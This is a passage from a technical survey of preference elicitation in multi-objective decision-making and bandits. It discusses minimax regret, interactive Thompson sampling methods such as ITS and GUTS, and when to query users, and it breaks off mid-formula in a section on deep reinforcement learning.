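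A 2018 paper gives a small example of a network with six routes. Three of them could be best, depending on how the user weights the two costs. These three have costs (5, 4), (1, 8) and (9, 2), where lower is better. The user prefers (1, 8) to (5, 4), which implies a weight of at least 0.5 on the first cost. At every such weight, (9, 2) has a higher weighted cost than (1, 8), so this one answer is enough to identify (1, 8) as the best route.

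Answers can also rule out unfinished routes. The system drops a route to a junction if, at every remaining weight, some other route to the same junction has a lower weighted cost. No continuation can change this, because it would add the same costs to both routes.

The researchers compared two ways of asking the user questions during the search with asking them afterwards. In the first, the system asks questions to decide which unfinished route to extend. In the second, it asks only when a newly completed route pushes the minimax regret above the tolerance. The figures are averages over 30 runs with simulated users.

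| Method | Five objectives, 200 nodes | Three objectives, 500 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Find all Pareto-optimal routes, then ask | 193 minutes, 23.5 questions | 29 minutes, 11.5 questions |
| Ask which route to extend | 2.2 minutes, 28.1 questions | 5.8 minutes, 10.6 questions |
| Ask about completed routes | 603 minutes, 13.1 questions | 154 minutes, 8.3 questions |

Benabbou and Perny conclude that asking during the search is better, but the table shows a trade-off. The fast method asks more questions when there are five objectives, and it asks about optimistic estimates of an unfinished route's cost, so the user may be choosing between routes that don't exist. The other method asks far fewer questions, all about real routes, but takes hours. The tolerance was very strict, at 0.01 when a single step could cost up to 100 on each objective. A looser tolerance would presumably reduce the time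 and the number of questions.

*Combining Preference Elicitation and Search in Multiobjective State-Space Graphs*, by Benabbou and Perny, allows nonlinear utility functions, and their 2018 paper covers spanning trees and assignment problems. LIP6's *LEROY Cassandre* page lists 2021 papers by Benabbou, Leroy, Lust and Perny that combine questions to the user with greedy search, which builds a solution one piece at a time, and local search, which improves a solution through small changes. For Markov decision processes, Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy first approximate the set of non-dominated policies and only then question the user.

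### When an answer is wrong

The main objection to this approach is that a single mistaken answer can permanently rule out the true weight, a problem that Bayesian beliefs are meant to solve. If the user with w = 0.55 accidentally answers "A" instead of "B", only the weights from 0.6 to 0.7 remain. The system then recommends A with a maximum regret of 0 and stops, although the user's actual regret is 0.5.

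Asking more questions might not expose a user's mistaken answer. Boutilier and colleagues do not consider inconsistent users, and they point out that their strategies never ask a question that the user could answer inconsistently. As a result, a mistake never shows up as a contradiction.

One reply is that people are most likely to make mistakes when two policies are almost equally good for them, and the loss from such a mistake is small. In the example, the true weight is only 0.05 outside the remaining interval. But a careless answer to an easy question can cause a larger loss. A user with w = 0.41 who said "A" by accident would lose 1.9.

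The system can also rule out fewer weights after each answer. If a user is unsure, Regan and Boutilier suggest recording that the two values are close, rather than forcing a choice. They leave wrong answers to future work, but suggest approximate constraints as one approach. For example, the system could take "A" to mean only that A is worth at least as much as B minus 0.5. This would keep all weights from 0.55 up, including the true one, and the system would correctly give A's maximum regret as 0.5. But the same margin also makes correct answers less informative. After the answer "B", B's maximum regret would be 0.5 instead of 0, so the system would need more questions to reach a tolerance below 0.5, and might never reach it.

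### Caution and computing cost

Minimax regret does not account for how likely each weight is. Suppose w could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9, but nine out of ten users have w = 0.5 and the tenth has w = 0.9. Minimax regret selects A for everyone, with an average regret of 0.9. A Bayesian system given these proportions would select B, with an average regret of 0.3, although the tenth user would lose 3. Boutilier and colleagues reply that a realistic initial belief is often hard to construct, whereas bounds are easier to obtain. They also found that a fairly small number of questions usually reduces the maximum regret so much that the caution makes little difference.

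Another criticism is that adding an option the system doesn't recommend can change its choice between two others. With w between 0.4 and 0.9, the system prefers A to B because A's maximum regret is 2 and B's is 3. If it discovers a new policy worth (0, 12), A's maximum regret rises to 3.2 and B's stays at 3, so it switches to B. A system that is still learning policies may therefore change its recommendation even though the user has said nothing new. Its guarantee also covers only the policies it has found so far.

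Which approach takes less computation depends on the problem. Minimax regret takes little computation when there are many objectives but only a short list of policies. With six objectives, it needs only linear programs with six unknown weights and one constraint per answer, whereas a fine grid of particles would be impractically large. However, the number of pairs of policies to check grows with the square of the number of policies, so checking every pair becomes impractical when there are very many policies. In a large Markov decision process with linear utility, a Bayesian system can find the policy with the highest expected utility by solving one ordinary single-objective problem with the average weights. Minimax regret also requires a search for the worst case, which limited Regan and Boutilier's exact method to small problems.

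Boutilier and colleagues note that a system with information about probabilities can also combine it with minimax regret. For instance, it could use a belief to choose questions and the maximum regret to decide when to stop. The limit on the loss would still depend on the user answering correctly.

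## How can a bandit algorithm learn its options and its user at the same time?

Minimax regret takes each policy's value vector as given. In a multi-objective bandit, the system has to estimate these vectors by pulling arms, and every pull of a poor arm adds to the user's cumulative regret. It also has to learn how the user trades off the objectives. What it learns about the user can rule out many arms, and what it learns about the arms can make many questions to the user unnecessary. Several algorithms that learn about both at once extend Thompson sampling, a method for ordinary bandits, where the reward is a single number.

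### Thompson sampling with one objective

Suppose A, B and C are arms and the system already knows that w = 0.55. It can then reduce every reward vector to one number, and the true means of these numbers are 5.5 for A, 6 for B and 4.5 for C. If the system always pulled the arm with the highest average so far, a few unlucky rewards from B could make it settle on A for good. But if it kept pulling all three arms equally, two-thirds of its pulls would go to A and C, which are worse than B. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem as a balance between using what is known and gathering new information.

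Thompson sampling strikes this balance through random draws. The system keeps a probability distribution over each arm's mean reward. In every round, it draws one value per arm from these distributions, pulls the arm with the highest value, and updates that arm's distribution with the observed reward.

For example, suppose the beliefs about A and B are normal distributions with means of 5.5 and 6, each with a standard deviation of 1. A's draw is higher than B's 36% of the time, so the system still tries A often. When both standard deviations have fallen to 0.2, A's draw is higher only 4% of the time. Reaching that point takes about 25 times as many pulls, because the standard deviation is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of pulls.

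### Two draws and a question

Hayes and colleagues describe Interactive Thompson Sampling (ITS), which dates from 2017, as a systematic approach to learning about the environment and the user simultaneously. ITS assumes that the user's utility is linear. It keeps a belief about each arm's mean vector and uses Bayesian logistic regression to maintain a belief about the user's weights. In every round, it samples from all these beliefs twice and finds the best arm under each set of samples.

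| | A | B | C | w | Best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draw | (10.4, 0.3) | (5.8, 6.1) | (0.2, 9.7) | 0.62 | A, worth 6.6 |
| Second draw | (9.7, 0.2) | (6.2, 5.9) | (0.1, 10.2) | 0.52 | B, worth 6.1 |

Here different arms win the two draws, so the system asks the user to choose between the vectors drawn for the winners, (10.4, 0.3) and (6.2, 5.9). A user with w = 0.55 values them at about 5.9 and 6.1 and picks the second. If the answer is correct, w is below 0.571, even though neither vector is exactly its arm's true mean. The system then pulls A, the winner of the first draw, and records the reward vector. If the same arm had won both draws, the system would have pulled it without asking the user.

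Questions become rarer as the beliefs narrow. Suppose that early on, a draw favours A 30% of the time, B 50% and C 20%. Two independent draws then disagree with probability

1 − (0.3² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = 0.62.

If A is best in 5% of later draws, B in 94% and C in 1%, two draws disagree about the best arm with probability 0.11. Once the system knows the arms well and is nearly sure that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, B is best in almost every draw, so the system rarely asks the user anything more.

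A related algorithm, utility-MAP UCB (umap-UCB), replaces the random draws with upper confidence bounds. In an ordinary bandit, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule pulls the arm with the highest value of

average reward + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of the round and n is how often the system has pulled that arm. Suppose that after 100 rounds the arms' average utilities, divided by ten to fit a scale from 0 to 1, are 0.55 for A, 0.60 for B and 0.45 for C. If the system has pulled A 20 times, B 70 times and C 10 times, the bonuses are 0.68, 0.36 and 0.96. C has the highest total, so the system pulls it next, although its average is the lowest. The bonus protects good arms from being abandoned after bad luck.

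The umap-UCB algorithm calculates utilities using the most probable weight vector given the user's answers, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. When the researchers tried ordinary logistic regression, its early estimates were nearly infinite, which made umap-UCB stop asking questions, so they used Bayesian logistic regression instead.

In the 2017 simulations, umap-UCB and ITS had only slightly more regret than versions of UCB and Thompson sampling that were given the user's true weights from the start. ITS did better than umap-UCB, perhaps because its draws reflect uncertainty about the weights as well as the arms.

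### Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling

ITS can query the user when the remaining uncertainty is about the arms, not the user's preferences. Suppose w = 0.55 is already known, but the arms' means are still uncertain. One draw might give A a mean of (11.2, 0.1) and make it the best arm, while the other favours B. ITS would then ask the user to compare two vectors whose utilities it could already calculate, when it should be pulling the arms more often. ITS also cannot represent nonlinear utility.

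Roijers and colleagues address both problems with Gaussian-process Utility Thompson Sampling (GUTS), which models the user's utility with a Gaussian process. Each round has seven steps:

1. Draw one mean vector for every arm.
2. Remove the arms whose drawn vectors are Pareto-dominated.
3. Draw two utility functions from the Gaussian process.
4. Find the best remaining arm under each function.
5. Test whether the rewards recorded so far for these two arms differ significantly.
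6. If the two arms are different, the test is significant and the waiting period since the last question is over, ask the user to compare the drawn vectors. Store the answer and restart the waiting period.
7. Pull the arm that was best under the first utility function, and store its reward vector.

The system applies both utility functions to the same drawn vectors, so any difference in their results comes only from preferences. If there were no uncertainty about the user's utility, the system would ask the user nothing, however uncertain its estimates of the arms were.

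GUTS has to remove dominated arms because a Gaussian process doesn't require utility to increase as the objectives improve. The removal lasts only for the current round, so a bad draw doesn't eliminate an arm permanently. For example, an arm with a true mean of (5.8, 6.1) might look dominated by B in one draw and not in the next. In the third step, the system only needs the two functions' values at the remaining arms. If three arms remain, it draws three utilities for the first function and three for the second.

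The significance test stops the system from asking about differences that may be due to chance. It uses Hotelling's T², which extends the familiar t-test to vectors. For two arms with n pulls each, average vectors x and y, and a pooled covariance matrix S,

T² = (n/2) (x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y).

Suppose the averages are (6, 6) and (4, 7), and each objective varies independently with a variance of 9. After 5 pulls of each arm, T² is 1.4, far below the threshold of about 22 for significance at the 1% level that Roijers and colleagues use. After 50 pulls of each, T² is 13.9 and the threshold has dropped to about 10, so the system may ask the user. Repeating the test in every round will produce some false alarms, but each one leads only to an unnecessary question.

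The test assumes normally distributed rewards. In a 2018 version of the work, *Interactive Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Multi-Armed Bandits for Any Utility Function*, Roijers, Zintgraf and colleagues suggest using a different test for other distributions, or skipping the test and accepting some unnecessary early questions. The algorithm in that version still drew the means twice, as ITS does.

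The waiting period represents a user who is busy or slow to answer. With a waiting period of 3, the system can ask at most one question every four pulls. It keeps pulling arms in the meantime, so it should have more information about them when it next asks.

### Simulations with GUTS

All the users in these experiments were simulated. Roijers and colleagues compared GUTS with "cheat-TS", a version of Thompson sampling that was given the user's true utility function. No real system would have this information, but the comparison shows how much regret comes from having to learn the user's preferences.

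The first problem had five arms and a user whose utility was 6.25 times the product of the two objectives. This user wants a balance, since a zero on either objective makes the utility zero.

| Mean vector | True utility | Linear utility at w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 0.56 | 0.5 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 1 | 0.4 |
| (0.8, 0) | 0 | 0.4 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.56 | 0.5 |

The best arm is (0.4, 0.4), but no linear utility function ranks it first. Whatever the weights, its linear utility is 0.4, and one of the two lopsided arms has a utility of at least 0.5. ITS therefore could not achieve sublinear regret, which is regret that grows more slowly than the number of pulls. If it keeps pulling a lopsided arm, the user loses 0.44 in utility with every pull, however many questions they answer.

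GUTS found the balanced arm, and without a waiting period its regret was close to that of cheat-TS. Longer waiting periods slowed its learning but did not prevent it. Drawing the means twice instead of once made no difference to regret but led to significantly more questions, which supports the argument for drawing them once.

The balanced arm is best only if the user judges each pull separately. Alternating between (0.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 0.1) gives an average of (0.5, 0.5), which beats the balanced arm's (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives and would have a utility of 1.56. For a user who cares about the average over time, GUTS would have learned the wrong behaviour. Roijers and colleagues acknowledge that their regret measure applies utility to the expected reward at each step, and they planned to develop other measures.

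A second problem, from organic farming, used the same mean vectors. In it, a grower wants two species of predatory insect to control a pest. The user's utility was the smaller of the two objectives, so (0.4, 0.4) was again best. The rewards followed Poisson distributions, whose variance equals their mean, so the best arm's variance was 0.4 on each objective, compared with 0.005 in the first problem. GUTS still had sublinear regret with waiting periods from 0 to 3, and it sent the user fewer queries than ITS even without a waiting period.

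A harder test used 30 random problems with 20 arms, two objectives and random cubic utility functions. After 1,500 pulls without a waiting period, GUTS had 5.8% more cumulative regret than cheat-TS. The researchers reported the effect of waiting periods after 500 pulls:

| Waiting period | Extra regret compared with cheat-TS | Questions compared with no waiting period |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pulls | 18.6% | 78.9% |
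| 10 pulls | 25.3% | 64.1% |
| 20 pulls | 38.8% | 45.4% |

The rows of this table can be compared with each other, but not with the 5.8%, which comes from a later point in learning. Raising the waiting period from 5 to 20 increased regret by 17% and cut the number of questions by 42%. Roijers and colleagues suggest that questions become more informative when the system has had time to learn about the arms. A waiting period of 20 allows at most 23 questions in 500 pulls, which a person could plausibly answer. Whether asking fewer questions is worth the extra regret depends on how much is at stake in each pull. Someone choosing a newsletter layout might accept the regret, but an ambulance dispatcher might prefer to answer more questions.

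The researchers repeated the test with two, four and six objectives and a waiting period of 10. With more objectives, regret remained sublinear, though less clearly, and the gap to cheat-TS widened. In the earlier version of the study, the significance test slightly but consistently reduced the number of questions on these problems without increasing regret.

With six objectives, even cheat-TS gave very uneven results, because nonlinear utility can magnify errors in the estimated means and may magnify them more for a poor arm than for the best one. In the five-arm problem, overestimating the second objective by 0.05 adds 0.13 to the utility of (0.4, 0.4) but 0.28 to that of (0.9, 0.1). A bandit with nonlinear utility can be much harder than an ordinary one, and the standard guarantees for Thompson sampling with normally distributed rewards don't apply, even when the learner knows the utility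 function.

The last experiment added noise to the user's answers, with two objectives and a waiting period of 5. Utilities ranged from about 1 for the worst arm to 5 for the best, and the noise levels were 0.1, 0.5 and 1, or 2%, 10% and 20% of the best utility. The first two levels gave very similar regret and no significant difference in the number of questions. At 20%, regret and the number of questions both jumped. In many runs, a series of wrong answers led GUTS to pull a worse arm more often. In one of these runs, it returned to the best arm before the end.

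If these levels are standard deviations, a user comparing two arms whose utilities differ by 0.5 would answer wrongly 24% of the time at the middle level and 36% of the time at the highest. GUTS therefore seems to tolerate frequent mistakes on close questions. However, the simulated errors were independent, and a real person's may not be.

### What researchers have proved

Roijers and colleagues do not prove a limit on how large GUTS's regret can become (a regret bound). They say that Gaussian processes make such a proof hard, and they consider the ability to fit any utility function more important. Other researchers have proved regret bounds for related problems, most of which require a different kind of feedback from the user.

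*Provably Efficient Multi-Objective Bandit Algorithms under Preference-Centric Customization* (Cao, Shi and Shroff, 2025) shows that if at least two arms are Pareto-optimal, any algorithm that ignores the user's preferences has regret that grows in proportion to the number of pulls for some users. The system therefore has to learn about its user, and a guarantee about the Pareto front doesn't ensure that its choices suit that user. For example, *Thompson Sampling for Multi-Objective Linear Contextual Bandit* (Park, Ann and Oh, 2025) presents the first Thompson sampling algorithm for its setting with a bound on Pareto regret, which measures how far the chosen arms fall short of the front. The algorithm doesn't ask the user anything, so it could keep choosing efficient arms that a particular user dislikes.

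Cao and colleagues then assume linear utility and study two kinds of feedback. In the easier case, the user reveals their current weights after every pull. The regret from learning the arms grows with the logarithm of the number of pulls. The extra regret from learning the user's weights stays below a constant, because the same feedback arrives whichever arm the system pulls.

In the harder case, the user gives only an overall rating, as a hotel guest might, and the system has to infer the weights by comparing these ratings with the reward vectors. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of the number of pulls. The best arms can be poor sources of information about the user, because the model lets the user's weights vary randomly from round to round and large rewards magnify this variation in the rating. In an example with 80 ratings per arm, an arm with a mean of (0.2, 0.2) gave a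 much better estimate of the weights than one with (0.8, 0.8). The algorithm therefore counts each rating in inverse proportion to the squared length of its reward vector, so a rating of (0.8, 0.8) counts one-sixteenth as much as a rating of (0.2, 0.2). It also adds two bonuses to each arm's estimated utility, one for uncertainty about the arm's rewards and one for what the arm could reveal about the user. Such a system may have to pull a bad arm to learn the user's preferences, whereas ITS and GUTS can ask the user a question instead.

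Users could also name their priorities, as in "a cheap and clean hotel". Cao and colleagues (2026) treat such a request as a ranking of the user's most important objectives, and use the Plackett-Luce model to calculate the probability of each ranking from the user's weights. They prove that these requests alone are not enough to determine the weights, because adding the same amount to every weight leaves the probabilities of all rankings unchanged. For example, users with weights of 1 and 0 and of 4 and 3 would both name the first objective first 73% of the time, but the first user prefers A, by 10 to 6, and the second prefers B, by 42 to 40.

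This obstacle arises because the model lets the weights add up to any total. If they had to add up to 1, as in most of the field, the system could work out the missing amount, provided the ranking model was correct. Cao and colleagues instead combine the requests with overall ratings, which improves on the earlier regret bound by a factor of √(log T), where T is the number of rounds. For a million rounds, this factor is about 3.7, ignoring constants. The bound doesn't require a request in every round, but requests must keep arriving at a steady rate, whereas the questions in GUTS become rarer.

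*Estimating Quality in Multi-Objective Bandits Optimization* (2017) comes closer to pairwise questions. It proves regret bounds for Thompson sampling with reward vectors and three families of preference functions. The system doesn't need to know the function, because an expert can pick a favourite from the estimated vectors. The expert would presumably have to do this before every pull, which is practical only if pulls are slow and few.

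Recent theory on learning from comparisons is encouraging. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, 2026) proves a regret bound under which learning from pairwise comparisons is as statistically efficient as observing rewards directly. Astudillo and colleagues, whose method asks for a separate answer on each objective, also gave the first convergence guarantee for a version of Thompson sampling that learns a single objective from comparisons. *A Finite Time Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Bayesian Optimization* (Lazzaro, Buffelli and colleagues, 2026) analyses how this algorithm performs after a finite number of rounds, using a kernel to model utility much as GUTS does.

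In this work on comparisons, however, the system doesn't observe reward vectors, and it asks the user in every round. GUTS can go many rounds without asking, and what it learns from one question applies to any arm with a similar mean vector. The new bounds don't cover this combination, so the evidence for GUTS still comes from simulations. Reymond and colleagues have since adapted the question rule from ITS to compare the two best arms under a single draw, and report that this produces more relevant questions.

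## Should the user be asked before, during or after learning?

ITS and GUTS query the user while still learning about the arms. A system could instead make all its queries before learning starts or after it ends. The timing determines whether the queries can be about real options, and how much effort the system spends on options the user doesn't want.

### The case for each

Asking first lets the system focus on policies that suit this user. If the answers show that w is between 0.5 and 0.6, it only has to learn B. But nobody knows yet what the policies can achieve, so the questions must be about hypothetical outcomes. A user might give careful answers about (9, 9) and (12, 5) when neither is possible. *Direct Preference-Based Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimization with Dueling Bandit* (2023) cites warnings that preferences stated this early can lead to faulty decisions. Hayes and colleagues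 add that the engineers often choose the trade-off, although the decision may belong to someone else, such as a government.

Asking after learning lets the user compare real policies and watch them run. The same set of policies can also serve other users, or the same user on another day. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a commuter who usually balances cost and time but has an important meeting today. But the system also trains policies nobody wants, and a large set can overwhelm the user.

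If the system asks the user during learning, each answer reduces what it still has to learn, and the questions become more realistic as its estimates improve. However, the user has to be available throughout training, which can take days. Reymond and colleagues expect that this involvement would also increase users' trust in the system, but they tested only simulated users.

Grouping the questions into sessions makes it easier for the user to be available. *Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* alternates between experiments and short sessions of questions. For example, a company could test several versions of its website in parallel, then have a data scientist compare pairs of results before the next batch. These results can be hypothetical, but at the end the data scientist picks from designs the company has tested.

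*Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that questions the user in a single session after a short trial phase. The system tunes the training settings of neural networks for accuracy and energy use, and each setting produces a Pareto front. It samples a few settings, asks the user to compare the resulting fronts, and then searches for better settings without asking anything more. In the main test, simulated users made 28 comparisons, the number of pairs among eight fronts. When these users judged a front by its hypervolume, a measure of how much of the space of outcomes it dominates, the final fronts scored 0.76 on average. If a user had picked the wrong quality measure to optimise, this average could have fallen to 0.52. Giovanelli and colleagues did not test asking at other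 times.

### A direct comparison

Reymond and colleagues compared different times to ask the user questions in a multi-objective bandit. The system has separate budgets for pulling arms and asking questions. Only its final recommendation counts, so pulling a poor arm only uses up a pull.

The system chooses arms by top-two Thompson sampling, which focuses on distinguishing the best arm from the second best. Half the time it pulls the arm that is best under a single draw from its beliefs, as in ordinary Thompson sampling. Otherwise it keeps drawing until a different arm comes out best, and pulls that one. The researchers tried this method with three fixed timings for the questions. They also ran a version that was given the user's utility function, and one that pulled every arm equally often before asking its questions.

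| Method | Runs that found the best arm | Bandits on which this timing did best |
|---|---|---|
| All questions first | 72.70% | 13.53% |
| Questions spread evenly | 75.07% | 86.38% |
| All questions last | 67.80% | 0.11% |
| Equal pulls, then questions | 66.96% | – |
| Utility known | 83.29% | – |

Asking last did worst of the three timings because the system had to choose its pulls without knowing anything about the user. Any arm that no other arm dominates could have been the best, so the system spread its pulls over too many arms. With 400 pulls and eight candidate arms, for example, it can give each arm about 50. If early answers had reduced the candidates to two, each could have had 200, which would halve the standard error of its estimated mean. Questions at the end can still reveal the user's weights, but by then the system has no pulls left to improve its estimates for the arms that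 matter to this user.

Asking first avoids this problem. The questions then compare almost random vectors, but the answers still narrow the range of possible weights. Spreading the questions out worked even better, probably because later questions could focus on the leading arms.

The result for asking first may be too favourable, because a simulated user can judge an invented outcome as easily as a real one. People who need to see what is possible before they know what they want would presumably give less reliable answers at the start.

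Reymond and colleagues give two different sizes for the experiment. Their text describes 30 bandits with 1,000 runs on each, but the table caption gives 10,000 bandits and 100,000 runs. The results fit the caption better, because 0.11% is 11 out of 10,000 bandits but less than one out of 30.

### Planning when to ask

Evenly spaced questions still follow a fixed schedule, so Reymond and colleagues developed Monte-Carlo Bayesian Utility Learning (MCBUL), which treats asking a question as one more action. With three arms, the system can pull A, pull B, pull C or ask the user at each step. It chooses by simulating the rest of the process many times.

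Suppose the system has 200 pulls and 10 questions left. To start a simulation, it draws an imaginary bandit and user from its current beliefs, for example arms A at (10.3, 0.2), B at (5.7, 6.2) and C at (0.4, 9.8), and a user with w = 0.48. It plays out the remaining 210 steps, with the imaginary arms returning random rewards and the imaginary user answering the questions. At the end, the system checks whether it would recommend the arm that is best for the imaginary user.

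Each simulation uses a new imaginary bandit, so the results reflect everything the system is uncertain about. If 71% of the simulations that begin with a question succeed, and those that begin with any of the pulls succeed less often, the system asks the real user a question. It then updates its beliefs with the answer and runs new simulations to choose the next step.

MCBUL records its simulations in a tree of possible sequences of actions and results, and uses an upper confidence bound to explore the promising branches more often. Where the tree ends, it uses top-two Thompson sampling. Rewards are continuous, so MCBUL groups similar ones into bins; otherwise no two pulls would lead to the same branch. With ten bins per objective, a pull has 100 possible results for two objectives but a million for six.

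The researchers tried two ways of scoring a simulation. One gives 1 if the recommendation is right and 0 if it is wrong. The other draws 1,000 samples from the beliefs at the end of the simulation and measures the share won by the most frequent winner. The second takes longer to compute, but a score such as 0.7 contains more information than a 0 or 1, so the system needs about a tenth as many simulations.

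With 100,000 simulations and the second score, MCBUL found the best arm in 78.38% of runs, compared with 74.48% for even spacing and 85.26% for the version that knew the user's utility function. MCBUL therefore closed a little over a third of the gap between the other two, and it beat even spacing on every bandit. With a million simulations and the simple score, MCBUL's average was higher than that of even spacing, but it did better on only 73.33% of the bandits. This share is 22 out of 30, so these results probably come from the 30 bandits described in the text, which would also explain why the figures for even spacing and known utility differ from those in the table.

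These tests used only simulated answers, linear utility and two objectives. Reymond and colleagues also say that MCBUL works poorly with many arms or objectives, because exploring the tree well enough then takes excessive computation. Running 100,000 simulations before each of 210 real steps would take 21 million simulations. This may be worthwhile if each real pull is a slow laboratory experiment, but not if a pull takes a fraction of a second. MCBUL also assumes that the user can answer at any time. A real system would need limits on when it can ask, such as the waiting periods in GUTS.

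### Evidence from sequential problems

There is much less evidence for problems in which the system has to learn whole policies. The most relevant study is *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Guo, 2024). Its system first trains a varied set of policies without asking the user anything, which takes 5% of the training steps on simulated robots and 1% on a simulated network of small power grids. It then alternates between asking the user and training policies that the user seems likely to prefer, with 40 interactions in total.

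Li and Guo gave the same number of training steps to algorithms that learn the whole Pareto front and leave the choice until afterwards. They measured the distance from each algorithm's best policy to a target representing the simulated user's wishes, so a shorter distance is better.

| Task, with a user who prefers the first objective | Asking during learning | Two algorithms that learn the whole front |
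|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robot | 2.36 | 3.80 and 4.72 |
| Swimming robot | 9.747 | 9.753 and 9.756 |

On the humanoid, neither of the other algorithms found the complete front, and asking during learning helped a lot. On the swimmer, they covered the front well, so asking during learning made almost no difference to the best policy. This fits the results for bandits. Focusing on one user helps most when the system doesn't have enough training to learn everything.

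Li and Guo also conclude that asking during learning beats asking before it, but their evidence is weak. They compare their system with four others, which differ from it in much more than timing. One also learns the user's weights from comparisons and uses them to guide training, while another learns for all preferences and adapts afterwards. The simulated users also always favoured a single objective. A real user could easily state such a simple preference in advance, so the experiment doesn't test how hard it is to describe a trade-off before seeing the options.

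A 2026 version of *Human-in-the-Loop Policy Optimization for Preference-Based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* adds a simulated four-legged robot, which learned to run more naturally and with less energy than it did with existing methods. This is further evidence that asking the user during training can work, but it does not isolate the effect of timing either.

Research on evolutionary search is relevant because such a search must also find the options before anyone can choose one. *Does Preference Always Help?* (Li, Liao and colleagues, 2019) compares three algorithms that ignore the user with six that aim for a reference point given in advance. With two objectives, the algorithms that ignored the user often covered the region of interest just as well. With more objectives, the front became too large for a limited number of solutions to cover, and the best of the reference-point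 algorithms did better than those that ignored the user.

Aiming for a reference point also worked badly when Li and colleagues placed the point far beyond what was possible. Some algorithms then spread their solutions over the entire front, and others ended up at its edge. Letting the user revise the point during the search partly solved this. Li and colleagues tested such revisions on share portfolios built from the data of 58 companies on the Shenzhen stock exchange. Early answers are therefore most useful when there are many objectives, but the system should let the user correct them.

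### One user or many

The number of users can matter more than any of these differences in performance. Let K be the number of policies in the whole set, m the number that the system trains for each user if it asks during learning, and c the cost of training one policy. Each question costs h in the user's time, and the system asks each user q₁ questions during learning or q₂ afterwards. For n users, the total costs are

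during: n(mc + q₁h)

after: Kc + nq₂h

Learning the whole set first is cheaper when

n > Kc / (mc + (q₁ − q₂)h).

Suppose training a policy costs €100 and asking the user a question costs €1. Asking after learning requires training the whole set of 50 policies, and choosing from it takes 10 questions. Asking during learning takes 20 questions and 6 policies per user. Asking before learning takes 10 questions and one policy.

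| Users | Before | During | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €110 | €620 | €5,010 |
| 8 | €880 | €4,960 | €5,080 |
| 9 | €990 | €5,580 | €5,090 |
| 50 | €5,500 | €31,000 | €5,500 |
| 100 | €11,000 | €62,000 | €6,000 |

Learning the whole set costs about eight times as much as asking during learning for a single user, but is cheaper for nine or more. Asking first costs least for up to 49 users, but the table leaves out the loss from a worse policy. For a single user, asking during learning costs €510 more than asking first, so it is better if answering hypothetical questions would leave that user with a policy worth €600 less to them.

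Asking during learning becomes more attractive as the number of objectives grows. A system that trains one policy for every weight vector in steps of 0.1 needs 11 policies for two objectives, 66 for three and 3,003 for six. With 3,003 policies and the other figures unchanged, training the whole set is worthwhile only for 493 or more users.

The comparison changes again if the system keeps the policies it has trained for earlier users, instead of starting from scratch for each user as in the model. If these policies all come from the same set of 50, training costs at most €5,000 in total, however many users there are. The system would train each policy only when a user first needs it. The main disadvantage would be that some users have to wait for training while others can choose at once.

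Another way to save training is to use one policy that takes the weights as an input and changes its behaviour accordingly. *PCHC* (2026) applies this to humanoid robots. *Promptable Behaviors* trains one such policy for household-style robot tasks and later infers each user's weights from demonstrations, comparisons of trajectories or spoken-style instructions. If training this policy cost as much as training ten ordinary ones, or €1,000, it would be cheaper than asking during learning from the second user on. However, the policy has to perform well for every weight vector, and *PCHC* reports that a key difficulty is estimating values accurately as the weights change. A small portfolio of well-chosen policies would also reduce the cost.

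### Choosing from a finished set

Zintgraf and colleagues argue that selecting the final policy is part of solving the problem, since a poor choice can waste a good set of policies. Before involving the user, the system should remove dominated policies and rerun the others to measure their values. Values estimated during training are often too high, because the system may have kept a policy only because of a few lucky runs.

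The user should then see the best and worst values available on each objective. Someone who had hoped for 9 on both may have to reconsider. The user can also rule out policies that miss a firm requirement, which reduces the number of questions needed and avoids the difficulty of learning strict limits from comparisons.

For two objectives and linear utility, the system can find the user's best policy with few questions. It first sorts the policies that are best at some weight from one end of the Pareto front to the other. If there are 64, it asks the user to compare the 32nd with the 33rd. The answer shows which half contains the user's best policy, so the system next asks about the two middle policies in that half, and keeps halving the set until one policy is left. With 64 policies, this takes six correct answers.

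With more objectives, the policies have no single order. The system can instead update its belief about the user's preferences after each answer, then choose the next pair of policies by how much the user's answer is expected to improve the final choice. It can stop asking when the most the user could still gain is too small to matter. It should then show a shortlist of perhaps three or four policies, with typical and bad runs of each, and let the user decide. The user may notice something that the objectives don't measure, such as a robot that moves in an alarming way.

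If the user's priorities change later, a few new questions may be enough to find a better policy in the stored set. But switching policies can cost money. In an example from Hayes and colleagues, a government that changes its plan for buying military equipment has to pay to wind down some production and start up other production. When switching costs money, the system should subtract this cost from the new policy's benefit before deciding whether to recommend it.

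## How is elicitation built into deep reinforcement learning and language model training?

In deep reinforcement learning, each policy is a neural network, and training can take millions of simulated steps. Systems that question a user during training differ mainly in what they need to learn. Some already have a reward function for every objective and only have to learn how the user trades the objectives off, while others have no reward functions and must learn the objectives from comparisons. If several people give the answers, the system also has to handle their disagreements.

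### Learning only the trade-off

Li and Guo's system is given the reward functions and spreads 40 questions to the user over the training of simulated robots. It first trains a small set of policies (six for two objectives, 21 for three), each with its own weight vector. In preliminary trials, Li and Guo found that questions asked before this stage were ineffective, because the first policies are so poor that comparing them can mislead the user.

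The system then repeats a cycle of asking, learning and training. To choose a question, it scores every policy π by

I(π) = μ(π) + α√(σ(π) n / n_π),

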